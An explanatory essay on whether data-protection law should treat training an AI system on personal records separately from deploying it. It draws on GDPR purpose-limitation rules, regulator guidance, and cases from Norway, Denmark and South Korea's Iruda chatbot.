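# Should permission to train an AI system be governed separately from permission to deploy it?

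## Two uses of personal data and the rule on reusing it

Training an AI system on personal records and deploying the trained system are separate acts, and they often affect different people. For example, a housing association might hold a file on every tenant of the past seven years, with income, household size, payments and letters. It holds these files lawfully, because it needed them to run the tenancies and has to keep its accounts for some years afterwards. It now wants to train a model to predict who will fall behind with the rent, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers by running it over the old files. It then wants to deploy the model, which means using it on people who apply for a flat next year. Does the right to do one of these things include the right to do the other?

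In Europe, most of the relevant law comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018 and which the United Kingdom kept in similar form after it left. The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable living person. It places the duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It has no chapter on AI, so a controller who wants to train a model must find permission in the general rules on "processing", which covers every operation on personal data from collection to erasure.

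### What happens to a person's record

CNIL (2024), the French data protection authority, divides an AI system's life into a development phase (design, building the dataset, training) and a deployment phase (use, maintenance, improvement). The file of a tenant who moved out in 2022 can serve as an example for both phases.

The association first collected this tenant's data to rent out the flat. For the model, it collects the data again from its own archive. Someone chooses which years and fields to take and copies them into a new dataset. The tenant notices nothing, but there is now a second copy that a second team can open.

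Staff then clean the data. They remove duplicates and mistakes, drop fields that are irrelevant to rent, and may replace the tenant's name with a code (pseudonymisation). The file remains personal data for as long as anyone can reasonably trace the code back to the tenant. Someone also labels the file with the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the tenant ever fell three months behind. Labelling can itself cause harm, because a clerk's hurried reading of an old letter can be recorded as fact. The checklist in CNIL's *Development of AI Systems* (2026) includes a duty to tell people about this stage.

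In training, the program feeds the tenant's entries into the model, which returns a guess, say a 30% chance of arrears. The label shows that the tenant did fall behind, so the program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make its next guess on a similar file higher. It repeats this process of comparing and adjusting for the other training files, usually many times. Developers hold some files back to compare versions of the model (validation) and to measure its accuracy at the end (testing). None of this leads to a decision about the tenant, but there is a risk of memorisation, where the model retains particular training examples that somebody could later extract.

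Deployment concerns someone else. The system scores an applicant using their income and household size, and a housing officer offers or refuses the flat. The applicant bears the consequence, while the 2022 file can stay in the archive. This is the usual pattern. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national regulators, remarks in passing in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that developers often design models to draw inferences about people other than those in the training data. The two groups can overlap, since the former tenant may apply again and the association may add this year's applicants to next year's training set.

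### A purpose, a legal basis and a condition for sensitive data

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR sets out the purpose limitation rule, which requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes and forbids further use that is incompatible with them. How precise a purpose must be depends on how much the developer knows about the later use. Where a system has one known use, CNIL lets the purpose of development follow from the purpose of deployment. Its example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train software that counts crowds at stations. If counting crowds is a valid purpose, so is developing the software. CNIL still treats development and deployment as separate processing operations, and the controller must examine the legal basis, the information given to people, the amount of data and the storage period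 for each.

Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so CNIL wants the developer to name both the type of system and the capabilities the developer can reasonably foresee. A purpose described as developing a large language model that can answer questions, translate, summarise and write computer code meets this requirement, while "development of a generative AI model" does not.

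The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates the acts more firmly. The ICO's *Generative AI second call for evidence*, which opened in February 2024, treats collecting a web-scraped dataset, developing a model and developing an application on top of it as three different purposes. The reason is that a controller cannot tell whether it needs a given piece of data, or whether people would expect the use, until it knows what the data is for. Technology trade bodies objected that development and deployment are cyclical, since some models keep learning from their users. The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* reports the objection but keeps the position, which 12 respondents, or 75%, supported. (The percentage must be of the 16 who filled in the survey, as 46 organisations replied in all.) The objection is right about engineering but does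 little to weaken the legal point. If the association scores an applicant on Monday and adds the same application to its training set on Friday, it has used one record for two purposes, and the applicant might reasonably accept one and refuse the other.

*Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* (Funta and Kohlenz, 2026) makes a finer division, treating training, validation and application as legally distinct stages, each of which may change the purpose. The guidelines in *Purpose limitation*, from the EU-funded research project PANELFIT, do the same. It is hard to see what a separate permission for validation would protect, because validation has no aim separate from training the model and affects the same people in the same way. Deployment has its own aim, and it affects different people or affects the same people differently.

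As well as a purpose, every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) recommends consent where the developer deals with people directly and they can refuse without losing anything, but acknowledges that developers often cannot obtain it. To ask for consent, the housing association would have to trace thousands of former tenants, and those who answered might differ from those who did not. It cannot rely on the tenancy contracts either, because a prediction model is not needed to perform a tenancy that has ended. A public body would look for a task that legislation gives it, while a private one will usually rely on legitimate interests.

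Article 9 prohibits the use of special category data, which include data on health, beliefs, sexuality and ethnic origin, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. The exception is required in addition to a legal basis. This matters for training because developers take records in bulk. Seven years of letters about unpaid rent, for example, will include some that mention an illness. In a 2023 ruling that the EDPB quotes, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, held that if a controller collects a mixed set without being able to separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

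### The legitimate interests test

Legitimate interests is the basis on which private developers most often rely, and it has three steps, all of which the controller must pass.

First, the interest must be lawful, clearly defined and real. It can be commercial. CNIL's examples for AI include offering a conversational assistant and detecting fraud, and reducing rent arrears would presumably also qualify.

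Next, the controller has to show that the processing is necessary, meaning that it cannot reach the same aim by a less intrusive route, such as using anonymised or synthetic data, or fewer fields. CNIL also wants developers to justify their choice of technique, and to document why they need machine learning at all where a method that uses less personal data might do. If a simple comparison of rent with income predicts arrears nearly as well as a model trained on whole files, the association fails this step.

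The last step is to weigh the interest against the rights of the people whose data the controller uses. The result depends heavily on what they could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller and what it told them. Safeguards such as early pseudonymisation, measures against memorisation, or a right to object, without giving reasons, before training starts can shift the balance.

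The balance differs between training and deployment. For training, the association weighs its interest against those of former tenants, who face a loss of control over their data and some risk of a leak. For deployment, it weighs its interest against those of applicants, who may lose a home because of a wrong score. A controller could pass the balancing test for training and fail it for deployment. It could also fail the test for training, by taking far too much data, and still build a tool that does applicants no harm.

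### When old data serve a new purpose

All this would apply even to data that the association gathered afresh for the model. Its files are old, and it collected them for something else, so it meets a further rule, the compatible-use test of Article 6(4). The test applies when the same controller wants to use data for a purpose that it did not foresee and announce at the time of collection. CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024) draws the consequence that a company which told customers from the start that it would use their data to improve its algorithms needs no compatibility test, though it still needs a legal basis for doing so. Where the test does apply, the controller must take into account, among other things:

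- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context of collection, in particular the relationship between the people and the controller;
- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include special category data or criminal records;
- the possible consequences of the new use for the people the data describe;
- the existence of appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

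The ban on incompatible use dates back to the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, long before the GDPR listed factors for judging compatibility. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 repeated the ban without explaining how to recognise an incompatible use. National authorities used different criteria until the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body of EU regulators that preceded the EDPB, collected them in *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013). The opinion has four factors, and the GDPR has five because its drafters split the nature of the data from the impact on people.

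The Working Party wanted reuse judged on substance, because merely comparing wordings would have encouraged companies to write vaguer privacy notices. Its example is a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. Using the customer's address for each delivery clearly fits the purpose for which it was collected. Sending the customer offers for organic dairy products needs some thought. A reasonable person would object if the shop secretly used data about customers' computers to give Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users. The Working Party would also apply the test more strictly where people had little choice about handing over their data. Rental applicants are an example, since few of them negotiate with the landlord over the application form.

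The European Commission's draft of the GDPR would have let a controller reuse data for an incompatible purpose if it had any legal basis other than legitimate interests. In 2013 the Working Party asked the legislators to delete this provision, arguing that reuse needs both a compatible purpose and a legal basis, so a new legal basis cannot make up for an incompatible purpose. It largely succeeded, and Article 6(4) as enacted exempts only reuse based on the person's consent or on a law that protects certain public objectives. The ICO nonetheless tells developers whose reuse is incompatible to "establish a new, separate purpose", which seems close to the approach the Working Party wanted to rule out.

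According to recital 50 of the GDPR, part of its explanatory preamble, compatible reuse requires "no legal basis separate from that which allowed the collection". Read literally, this would extend the association's permission for its tenancies to training its model. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* calls the sentence misleading and argues that every use needs an Article 6 ground, though often the same one as before. CNIL agrees that a controller must always identify one. Their reading is safer because a recital cannot override an article, and Article 6 makes no exception for reuse.

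### Research and statistics

Under Article 5(1)(b), further use for scientific or historical research, statistics or archiving in the public interest does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the controller has suitable safeguards. Training a model is a statistical procedure, so developers have an obvious reason to want this provision to cover it.

The Article 29 Working Party tied it to "functional separation", which means that nobody may use the data to support decisions about the individuals in them. It distinguished organisations that look for trends from those interested in particular people, and thought the second group would almost always need opt-in consent. An organisation that trains a model doesn't fit neatly into either group. The association looks for a trend among former tenants, then acts on other people, so it might fully respect functional separation for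 the former tenants.

CNIL interprets a statistical purpose as one that aims at aggregate figures for their own sake, not at later individual or collective decisions. Training a model doesn't qualify just because it uses statistical techniques, since the developer wants the model, not the figures. Training can still count as scientific research, which CNIL readily accepts for universities and publicly funded projects. A private company without such funding must in principle show that its work is novel, creative, uncertain in outcome, systematic and reproducible. A proof of concept for a method that learns from less data, written up for publication, could qualify, but a tool for sorting rental applications would be unlikely to.

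### The Digi judgment

The CJEU applied the five factors in 2022, in a non-AI case about copying a customer database for a technical purpose. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, one of Hungary's largest internet and television providers, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", who looks for security holes in order to report them, accessed data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi repaired the fault, offered the hacker a reward, deleted the copy and reported the breach. The Hungarian data protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000, for keeping the copy for nearly 18 months with no purpose. Digi sued, and the Budapest court asked the CJEU whether the copy had breached purpose limitation.

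In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the CJEU first held that copying data into a new database is "further processing", as is anything else a controller does with data after collecting them, whatever the aim. This applies directly to training sets. The parties disagreed about whether the aim had changed. Digi said that it made the copy to keep subscribers' data available until it had corrected the errors, and that this was still the original purpose of serving them. The authority said the copy had a new purpose, running tests and correcting errors. The Court adopted the authority's description, which the Budapest court had also used, and went through the factors.

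The Court found a specific link between the purposes, because errors in the subscriber database could damage the service for which customers had signed up. On context, it held that such testing did not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. On the remaining three factors, it found nothing in the file to suggest that the data were sensitive, that the testing "as such" had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but it left the Budapest court to check. The words "as such" matter because an outsider had broken into the copy, and the Court did not count the break-in against the decision to make it. It concluded that purpose limitation does not prevent a controller from building a test database from existing records if the new use is compatible under Article 6(4).

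Digi was not allowed to keep the copy after the tests ended, though, because the principle of storage limitation in Article 5(1)(e) lets a controller keep data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. Digi said it had kept the copy through an oversight, but the Court held that this was irrelevant. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that when the case returned to Hungary, the Metropolitan Court annulled part of the authority's decision but upheld the objection to the long storage.

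The housing association would do less well than Digi on nearly every factor. Digi tested the database to serve the customers whose data it copied, whereas the association's former tenants gain nothing from a tool for screening newcomers. They gave their data because they needed somewhere to live, and could hardly have foreseen this use. The letters also contain health data. Safeguards could help, especially if the association left out the letters and deleted the training set afterwards. CNIL recommends deletion unless the developer can document a need to keep the data for maintenance.

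One limit of the test in Article 6(4) is that it concerns consequences for "data subjects", the people whose data the controller reuses. For former tenants, these may be slight. An applicant who loses a flat because of the model is not in the old files, so on the most natural reading that loss does not count when the association considers whether it may train the model, though it does count when the association considers whether it may deploy it.

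### One permission, two, or two that depend on each other

The law could handle the association's plan in one of three ways. The first is to treat building and using the screening model as a single act, with one purpose and one legal basis, so that anyone entitled to use the model is also entitled to build it from the records at hand. This is simple and suits a body that develops a tool only for its own use, but it gives nobody a reason to consider the former tenants separately.

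It could require two independent permissions. The association would then justify training to the people in the files and deployment to the people it scores, and failing to justify one would not affect the other. A model built from files the association had no right to reuse could still be deployed if its use on applicants was lawful.

Or it could require two permissions and link them. The association would still have to justify training and use separately, but the intended use would help decide whether it may train, and a defect in the training could limit or block the use. CNIL already applies the first part of this link to systems with a known use, since it bases the legitimacy of the training purpose on that of the deployment purpose. The second part, that unlawful training can affect later use, is much more contested.

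## Norway's welfare agency: allowed to use a model but not clearly to train it

NAV, the Norwegian labour and welfare administration, has faced the housing association's question in practice. It follows up people on long sick leave, and it had used the records of people whose leave had ended to build a model that predicts how long a person's leave will last. NAV took the almost finished tool to the "regulatory sandbox" run by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, where the authority's staff and an organisation work through the legal problems of one project together. Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area, although it is not in the EU.

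The project produced a final report, *Sluttrapport fra sandkasseprosjektet med NAV* (2022), published by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. The report contains advice and no binding decision. Participants may choose whether to follow the advice, according to *NAV*, the authority's English summary.

### A prediction in week 17

Norwegian law sets several deadlines for following up a long sick leave. The employee and the employer must meet within seven weeks. At eight weeks NAV, the welfare agency, checks whether the employee is active in some way or qualifies for an exemption. Before the leave passes 26 weeks, NAV must consider holding a second "dialogue meeting" with the employee, the employer and the doctor or other practitioner who certified the leave. It has to decide as early as week 17, so an adviser must predict whether the person will have recovered nine weeks later.

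NAV suspected that many of its meetings were unnecessary and wasted everyone's time. The model would show the adviser a predicted length of leave, three factors that pointed to a longer absence, and three that pointed to a shorter one. The adviser would weigh this against the other information in the file before deciding whether to call the meeting.

### What the statutes covered

The GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interests when they perform their tasks. NAV relied instead on Article 6(1)(e), which covers the exercise of public authority. Because the records contain health data, it also relied on the Article 9 exception for obligations and rights in social security law. Both require a supplementary basis in national law. That law need not mention the exact processing, but it must limit how an authority may use people's data and be clear enough for them to foresee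 that use. More intrusive uses require clearer law.

NAV pointed to four provisions:

- section 8-7 a of the National Insurance Act, which requires the second dialogue meeting except "when such a meeting is assumed to be obviously unnecessary";
- section 21-4 of the same Act, a general power to collect information for NAV's tasks;
- section 17 of the Public Administration Act, which requires an authority to inform itself as well as possible before it decides a case;
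- section 4 a of the NAV Act, a power to process personal data.

Datatilsynet considered the legal question separately for the development phase and the application phase (deployment), because the two phases use different people's personal data in different ways.

The legal basis for using the model was easier to establish than the basis for training it. When a nurse is in week 17 of sick leave, an adviser already has to read her diagnosis and absence history to decide about her meeting, under statutes written for that purpose. The model would process the same information. NAV argued that it needed no special statutory authority to use the model as long as doing so was proportionate. It considered whether the model would be more intrusive than the existing procedure and whether it needed all the data it planned to use, and found no obstacle on either point. Datatilsynet agreed that NAV could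 have a legal basis for using the model.

NAV developed the model using the records of many people who were no longer on sick leave, and none from the people whose meetings it would help to decide. Datatilsynet thought that a power to process data to decide whether a particular meeting is unnecessary does not, on a natural reading, include a power to build a tool for deciding such cases. Development also used far more data than any ordinary assessment. Much of it was health data, including diagnoses, absence histories and text that doctors had written in the free-text field of the sick note. Such intrusive processing needed a clear legal basis, and Datatilsynet doubted that NAV's statutes provided one, though it did not call the development unlawful.

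If NAV's duty under section 17 included building a tool because better tools lead to better-informed decisions, any authority could use all its old files for any tool that might improve its work, and citizens could no longer learn from the statute what happens to their data. Datatilsynet accepted that society could benefit if NAV developed AI and that this model might later lead to better follow-up of sick people, but it did not think either point removed the doubt about whether NAV could train the model.

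### How the doubt about training reached the use

Datatilsynet held that NAV could use the model to support decisions about meetings only if it had a legal basis for developing the model, which it probably lacked. This condition decided the outcome, since NAV's case for deployment was otherwise good. However, Datatilsynet did not derive the condition from a particular article of the GDPR, so its report is better evidence of how one regulator links permission to train with permission to deploy than of why the link must hold.

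The permission for deployment covered only a tool that supports an adviser, but NAV hoped eventually to automate the whole process of calling meetings. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless an exception applies. Datatilsynet thought that calling someone to a meeting could fall under this prohibition, because the person must then attend and could, in an extreme case, lose their sickness benefit. A decision not to call a meeting might fall outside it if the person had a real opportunity to ask for one.

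To check whether the model discriminates, NAV has to know who belongs to which group. It can more easily use information already in the model, such as age or diagnosis, than information brought in only for the check. The new information would need its own assessment of lawfulness, and people on sick leave would probably not expect NAV to use it. A narrow permission for development can therefore make it harder to find out whether the model is fair.

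### The argument for going to the legislature

Datatilsynet saw NAV's difficulty as a general one, because the laws that let public bodies process personal data seldom have wording that also covers machine learning. It concluded that NAV would need a clear and explicit basis in legislation to develop the model further. It also argued that making such a law, with its consultations and official studies, would help give the development and use of AI in public administration a democratic foundation.

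This argument is stronger for training than for deployment. The nurse in week 17 is in contact with NAV and can ask about the prediction, and NAV planned to tell people in her position that they could object to it. NAV's planned explanations were mainly for advisers and people on sick leave, so someone who had gone back to work three years earlier would not receive one. A public consultation at least lets patient groups or unions speak for such people before NAV uses their records. But its value depends on how much the proposed law specifies, and the later Danish experience leaves some doubt about whether it will specify enough.

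### The opposite answer in Denmark

In *The use of artificial intelligence by public authorities* (2023), the Danish Data Protection Agency, also called Datatilsynet, agrees with its Norwegian counterpart that developing an AI system is a purpose in itself, even if the authority's long-term aim is to use the system in its daily work. It also agrees that a more intrusive use requires a clearer law, but it thinks the law can usually be less clear for development than for deployment.

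Its reason is that citizens rarely notice any direct consequence when an authority trains a model on their data. The agency does recognise that authorities may accumulate unnecessary copies of data and protect training sets less well than their live systems, and that citizens are unlikely to expect the reuse. Deployment carries greater risks, since the output can influence whether someone gets a benefit or a treatment. In one of the agency's examples, a municipality wants to train a tool on old applications for prostheses, corsets and orthopaedic shoes so that it can handle new ones faster. The agency considers this compatible with the original purpose, partly because the people in the old cases already have their decisions.

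Danish tax law already has separate provisions for training and deploying a model. Section 67a of the Tax Control Act lets the tax administration combine its records to develop IT systems, including machine learning models that recognise signs of fraud. Section 68, on linking records, governs the use of a model once it exists.

The agency applied its approach in 2023 to Copenhagen, which wanted a model to predict which citizens needed rehabilitation training and would benefit from it. The Danish ministry of higher education (Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet) summarises the agency's opinion in the notes to a later bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af SU-loven* (2025). According to the summary, Copenhagen could develop and retrain the model under the existing provisions of the Social Services Act, which oblige it to provide rehabilitation training. It could not put the model into operation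 under them, because they were not clear enough for such an intrusive use.

The Danish answer is close to the reverse of the Norwegian one, and the difference between the tools does not fully explain why. Both models used health records to predict how an individual's health would develop. The stakes in deployment were different, though. A wrong prediction in Norway might leave someone without a meeting they could still request, while in Copenhagen it might influence whether they received rehabilitation. That may account for the different answers on use. On training, the two authorities seem to disagree about what makes processing intrusive. The Norwegian authority looked at how much sensitive data NAV took and from whom, while the Danish one mainly asked what would happen to those people as a result. The Danish approach captures the harm that is easiest to see, but it gives little weight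 to a former patient's interest in not having a stranger's project use their diagnosis, whether or not anything happens to them afterwards.

Danish authorities have another legal route for training, which further separates training from deployment. Section 10 of the Danish Data Protection Act allows the use of sensitive data solely for statistical or scientific studies of substantial importance to society. The Danish Data Protection Agency would accept a municipality training a model to learn what causes children not to thrive, but not an authority that mainly wants to process home adaptation grants faster. Authorities cannot rely on Section 10 for deployment. According to Københavns Kommune, Copenhagen's municipal administration, the Danish city of Aalborg could not put its rehabilitation algorithm into operation because it had processed the data under the rules for research projects.

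The Danish approach thus lets authorities train models that they may never be able to use. Küçüksu and Olsen, in the Danish journal *Politica*, describe a "digital graveyard" of public AI systems that authorities shelved before use, despite millions in state funding. They blame unclear rules and the agency's doubts about deployment, and add that several municipalities shut down their systems for fear of breaking the law. The agency's guidance does tell authorities to examine the legal basis for a system's whole life cycle before they start. An authority that follows this advice will not collect thousands of health records for a tool it has no prospect of using.

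### Three thousand applications for a disability supplement

The next Danish case involved a supplement to student grants for students with a permanent disability that severely limits their ability to take a job. In 2024 the average application took about six months to process, and 64% of cases lacked information, such as medical documents describing how well the student could currently function. The Danish Agency for Higher Education and Science, which runs the scheme, wanted a tool to check whether new applications had enough documentation. If one did not, a member of staff would look at the case and ask the applicant for more. The tool would play no part in deciding who received the supplement.

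*Danish watchdog rejects web notice for AI trained on 3,000 student files* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agency intended to train the system on about 3,000 past applications, including identity numbers, incomes and information about health and social conditions, and to add future applications as they arrived. In its opinion of 12 June 2024, the data protection authority found that the existing student aid law covered development, since it obliges the agency to decide on these applications, but that operating the tool would require "a relatively clear supplementary national legal basis".

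Although the authority demanded less of the law for training, it made the training conditional on the student aid agency informing applicants individually, by post or digital mail. A notice on the agency's website would not be enough. The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about a new purpose before reusing their data for it, unless they already know. Someone who received the supplement years ago has no reason to visit the website, and people cannot object to a reuse they do not know about. The authority also called the students "a vulnerable target group".

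The government then asked parliament for the missing legal basis. Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet proposed a new section 39 a of the student aid Act, which would let the minister make rules on using AI to support case handling, including rules on personal data. The ministry wrote in the notes that it did not intend the power to cover profiling or automatic decisions. The ministry's *Høringsnotat om forslag til lov om ændring af SU-loven* (2025) records that student organisations welcomed the restriction of AI to a supporting role, which disability organisations also stressed. The data protection authority replied that it could not tell from a clause of this kind whether the legal basis was clear and precise enough, and that it expected the ministry to consult it again on the detailed rules.

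Parliament passed the law in June 2025. The detailed rules followed four days after the date of the Act, in an order titled *Bekendtgørelse om Uddannelses- og Forskningsstyrelsens anvendelse af kunstig intelligens*, published on Retsinformation, Denmark's official legal database. The order took effect on 1 July 2025 and allows the agency to process data to develop and operate AI tools, and to improve the methods and models behind them. The data may include health information, family circumstances and criminal offences, and may come from publicly available sources. The agency must publish on its website the cases in which it uses AI, and review its tools periodically.

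This permission is much broader than a tool for spotting missing documents required. The student aid agency also signed the order itself, so the body that wanted to use the data wrote the detailed terms for its use. Parliament debated and passed the enabling clause, and the consultation on the draft bill lasted 36 days, so the process had some of the democratic backing that the Norwegian authority hoped for. But the choices that matter most to the people in the files, such as which data the agency may use for training and how long it may keep them, were left to the order. If a law-making process is meant to let people consider these choices in public, the statute itself would need to contain more of them.

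The law also did not settle whether the tool would ever run. In a written answer to parliament in March 2025 (Egelund 2025, *L 152*), the minister, Christina Egelund, said the agency was preparing a pilot project and expected to decide that year whether there were grounds to put the tool into operation. In November 2026, Rijo still treated whether the tool was running as an open question.

The Danish model of legislation has spread to employment services. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, has told its members about a new legal basis for developing and training AI models in this field and for using them to support caseworkers, again without automatic decisions. Covering both in one provision is convenient, but it makes people less likely to ask separately what is owed to those whose old files are used for training.

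### An insurer's closed claims

Tryg, an insurer with about six million customers, mainly in Scandinavia, is a useful comparison because private companies do not need a statute before they act. Datatilsynet's *Dokumentassistent som støtteværktøj i forsikringssager* (2025) reports on Tryg's project in the Danish authority's own sandbox. When Tryg assesses the degree of permanent injury after an accident, a claims handler and a medical consultant often have to read 20 to 50 pages of records, and sometimes more than 100. Tryg wanted a language model to summarise them.

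Tryg ran an existing open-source model on its own systems and did not train it in the strict sense. It adjusted the prompts, the written instructions that steer the model, after medical consultants had commented on the results. It selected 200 closed claims from a pool of 16,000 and used 20 for development and 180 for testing. The Danish authority still treated this work as a separate purpose from handling claims, so Tryg had to apply the compatible-use test of Article 6(4).

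The authority did not decide whether Tryg passed, but its initial view was that several things counted in Tryg's favour. The tool would support the same process for which Tryg had collected the records. Tryg had a direct relationship with the claimants, would pseudonymise the claims, and would give only a few additional employees access. Since the claims were closed, Tryg expected no direct consequences for the claimants. Two things counted against Tryg. The records contained a lot of health data, and it is hard for claimants to understand what testing an AI system on their files involves.

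Much depended on what Tryg had told its customers. Since 2019 its privacy policy had said that it used data for statistics, analyses and predictive models to improve its technical solutions, among other things. In 2024 Tryg explicitly added the development and training of AI models. It left out all claims from people who had received a version of the privacy policy older than the 2019 one, and concluded that it did not need to send a new notice. That conclusion is questionable, because few people who read the 2019 wording would have inferred that a language model might one day summarise their medical records. The authority did not rule on the point, though it discussed with Tryg how to explain such a use to claimants, perhaps with graphics.

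If the new use is compatible, Tryg would also need no new Article 6 basis for it, because the Danish authority, unlike CNIL, reads recital 50 of the GDPR literally.

Tryg's route was easier than NAV's in one important respect. Tryg could announce a new purpose in its own privacy policy and rely on its relationship with its customers, while NAV had to find permission in statutes that parliament had written for other purposes. Tryg also used 200 files, compared with about 3,000 at the Danish student aid agency and a large volume at NAV. This doesn't show that the law favours companies in general, since the Danish Data Protection Agency says in its guidance that public authorities have more room than private firms to reuse data for new purposes.

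Tryg's advantage also doesn't extend to health data, which requires an Article 9 exception even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. When Tryg handles ordinary claims, the exception for establishing legal claims applies, because it must decide what it owes an injured person. Tryg wanted to use the same exception for development because the tool would support current and future claims. The authority replied that development normally serves a different purpose from a company's daily business, and it left open whether this exception or any other would apply. A public authority in the same position can ask the legislature for a provision, as the student aid agency did. Tryg can't, but with only 200 closed claims, it could write to the claimants and ask for their explicit consent.

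## South Korea's Iruda chatbot: private chats reused as training data

Tryg had told its customers that it built predictive models, but Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, had told users of its apps only that it might use their data to develop new services. The apps, Text At and Science of Love, gave relationship advice by analysing conversations that users submitted from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. Scatter Lab then used the same conversations to build Iruda (also written Lee Luda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which it released on Facebook Messenger in December 2020.

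More than 750,000 people used Iruda within a month. Many complained of racist, homophobic and ableist replies. Press reports led the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national data protection authority, to open an investigation on 12 January 2021. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot that month.

### What the Commission decided

The Commission gave its decision on 28 April 2021. *South Korea*, a summary of the case by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as the first time the Commission had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 users without deleting or encrypting the names, mobile numbers and addresses in them.

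Scatter Lab trained a model on the whole collection of messages. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda selected its replies. A stranger could therefore receive a sentence that a woman had typed to her boyfriend. Unlike at NAV, deployment also affected the people in the old records, because it could expose their words.

Scatter Lab argued that users had consented by accepting terms at login to the apps, which listed "New Service Development" among the uses of their data. The Commission held that this was not explicit consent, because users could not have anticipated from these words that their messages would be used to develop and operate a chatbot. Scatter Lab had therefore gone beyond the purpose for which it collected the data.

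The Commission reached this conclusion for development and operation together. Because the clause described neither, the Commission could decide the case without separating them, which leaves open what a clause about training alone could have permitted. Someone might agree to let a model learn from their chats in bulk but refuse to let a chatbot send their sentences to strangers.

Each conversation also had another party, who had not accepted the apps' terms and whose words made up a large part of the data. The findings in Future of Privacy Forum's summary do not turn on this person's lack of consent. A strict rule that both sides must agree would have threatened the advice service as well, because a user cannot get advice on a conversation without submitting the other half. (Meta's later plan to train on European users' posts, which the Irish regulator examined, left private messages out.)

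The Commission also found a breach unrelated to users' conversations with Iruda. From October 2019, more than a year before the chatbot's release, Scatter Lab had AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing website, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. The messages revealed 22 first names, 34 locations, and users' gender and relationships. Korean law allows some uses of pseudonymised data without consent, but forbids companies to include identifying details when they share such data. Scatter Lab, which did not check users' ages, was also accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent.

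According to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, the Commission found eight violations, issued corrective orders and imposed a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million won. The total was about $92,900, or roughly 15 cents per user. The Commission's chair, Yoon Jong-in, said the experts it consulted had disagreed.

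### The users' lawsuit

By 21 January 2021, before the decision, 286 people had signed up for a collective lawsuit over Scatter Lab's use of their messages, Kang reported at the time in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour and ordered Scatter Lab to pay up to 400,000 won (roughly $300) per person.

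*South Korea*, a summary of the judgment by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected Scatter Lab's defences that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the messages and that training the chatbot was scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary. If building an entertainment product counted as research, almost any company could train on its customers' private messages without asking them. CNIL takes a similarly narrow view of research.

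Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as under appeal. The total damages also depend on how many people sue. If 300 people received the maximum, Scatter Lab would pay 120 million won, slightly more than the Commission's fine. If all 600,000 users did, it would pay 240 billion won.

Scatter Lab relaunched Iruda in 2022. The new version replied with sentences that the company had written or a model had generated, instead of users' stored messages. This removed the most direct exposure of the old chats, but it did not affect whether a company may train on such chats.

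### Guidance for each stage

The Commission began to answer that question in guidance. In 2023 the Commission (개인정보위) issued a press release, *신뢰 기반 인공지능 데이터 규범, 첫 발 떼다*, announcing principles for handling personal data at each stage of an AI system's life. It noted a growing worry that developers of language models, self-driving cars and service robots were processing data in ways people could not predict. In July 2024 it issued a guide on publicly available data, which accepts legitimate interests as a possible legal basis for training on such data. The Commission (PIPC) also lists a risk management model from December 2024 and guidelines on generative AI from August 2025 among its measures to reduce legal uncertainty.

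Guidance can interpret the Personal Information Protection Act but cannot add to it. A company that had collected data under consent or a contract still needed separate consent, or another legal basis, to use it for another purpose. In January 2025 the Commission announced plans to change this. Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025), a law firm's note on the plan, describes two proposals. One would let researchers use original data, with the Commission's approval, where pseudonymised data would not be enough. The other would widen the legal grounds for processing to take account of AI developers' legitimate interests or the public interest. Parliament later passed an amendment that follows the first proposal.

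A few companies could already use original data through the regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends particular rules for a limited trial. The patent attorney 권 (2026), in *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, describes three trials from 2026. In one, a care system for severe trauma records video in resuscitation rooms, and the hospital asks for consent afterwards because many patients are unconscious. Another let developers of delivery robots use unaltered street video, and the third tested software that detects phone fraud from voices. 권 points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to join the sandbox. They are in the same position as the people at the other end of the KakaoTalk conversations.

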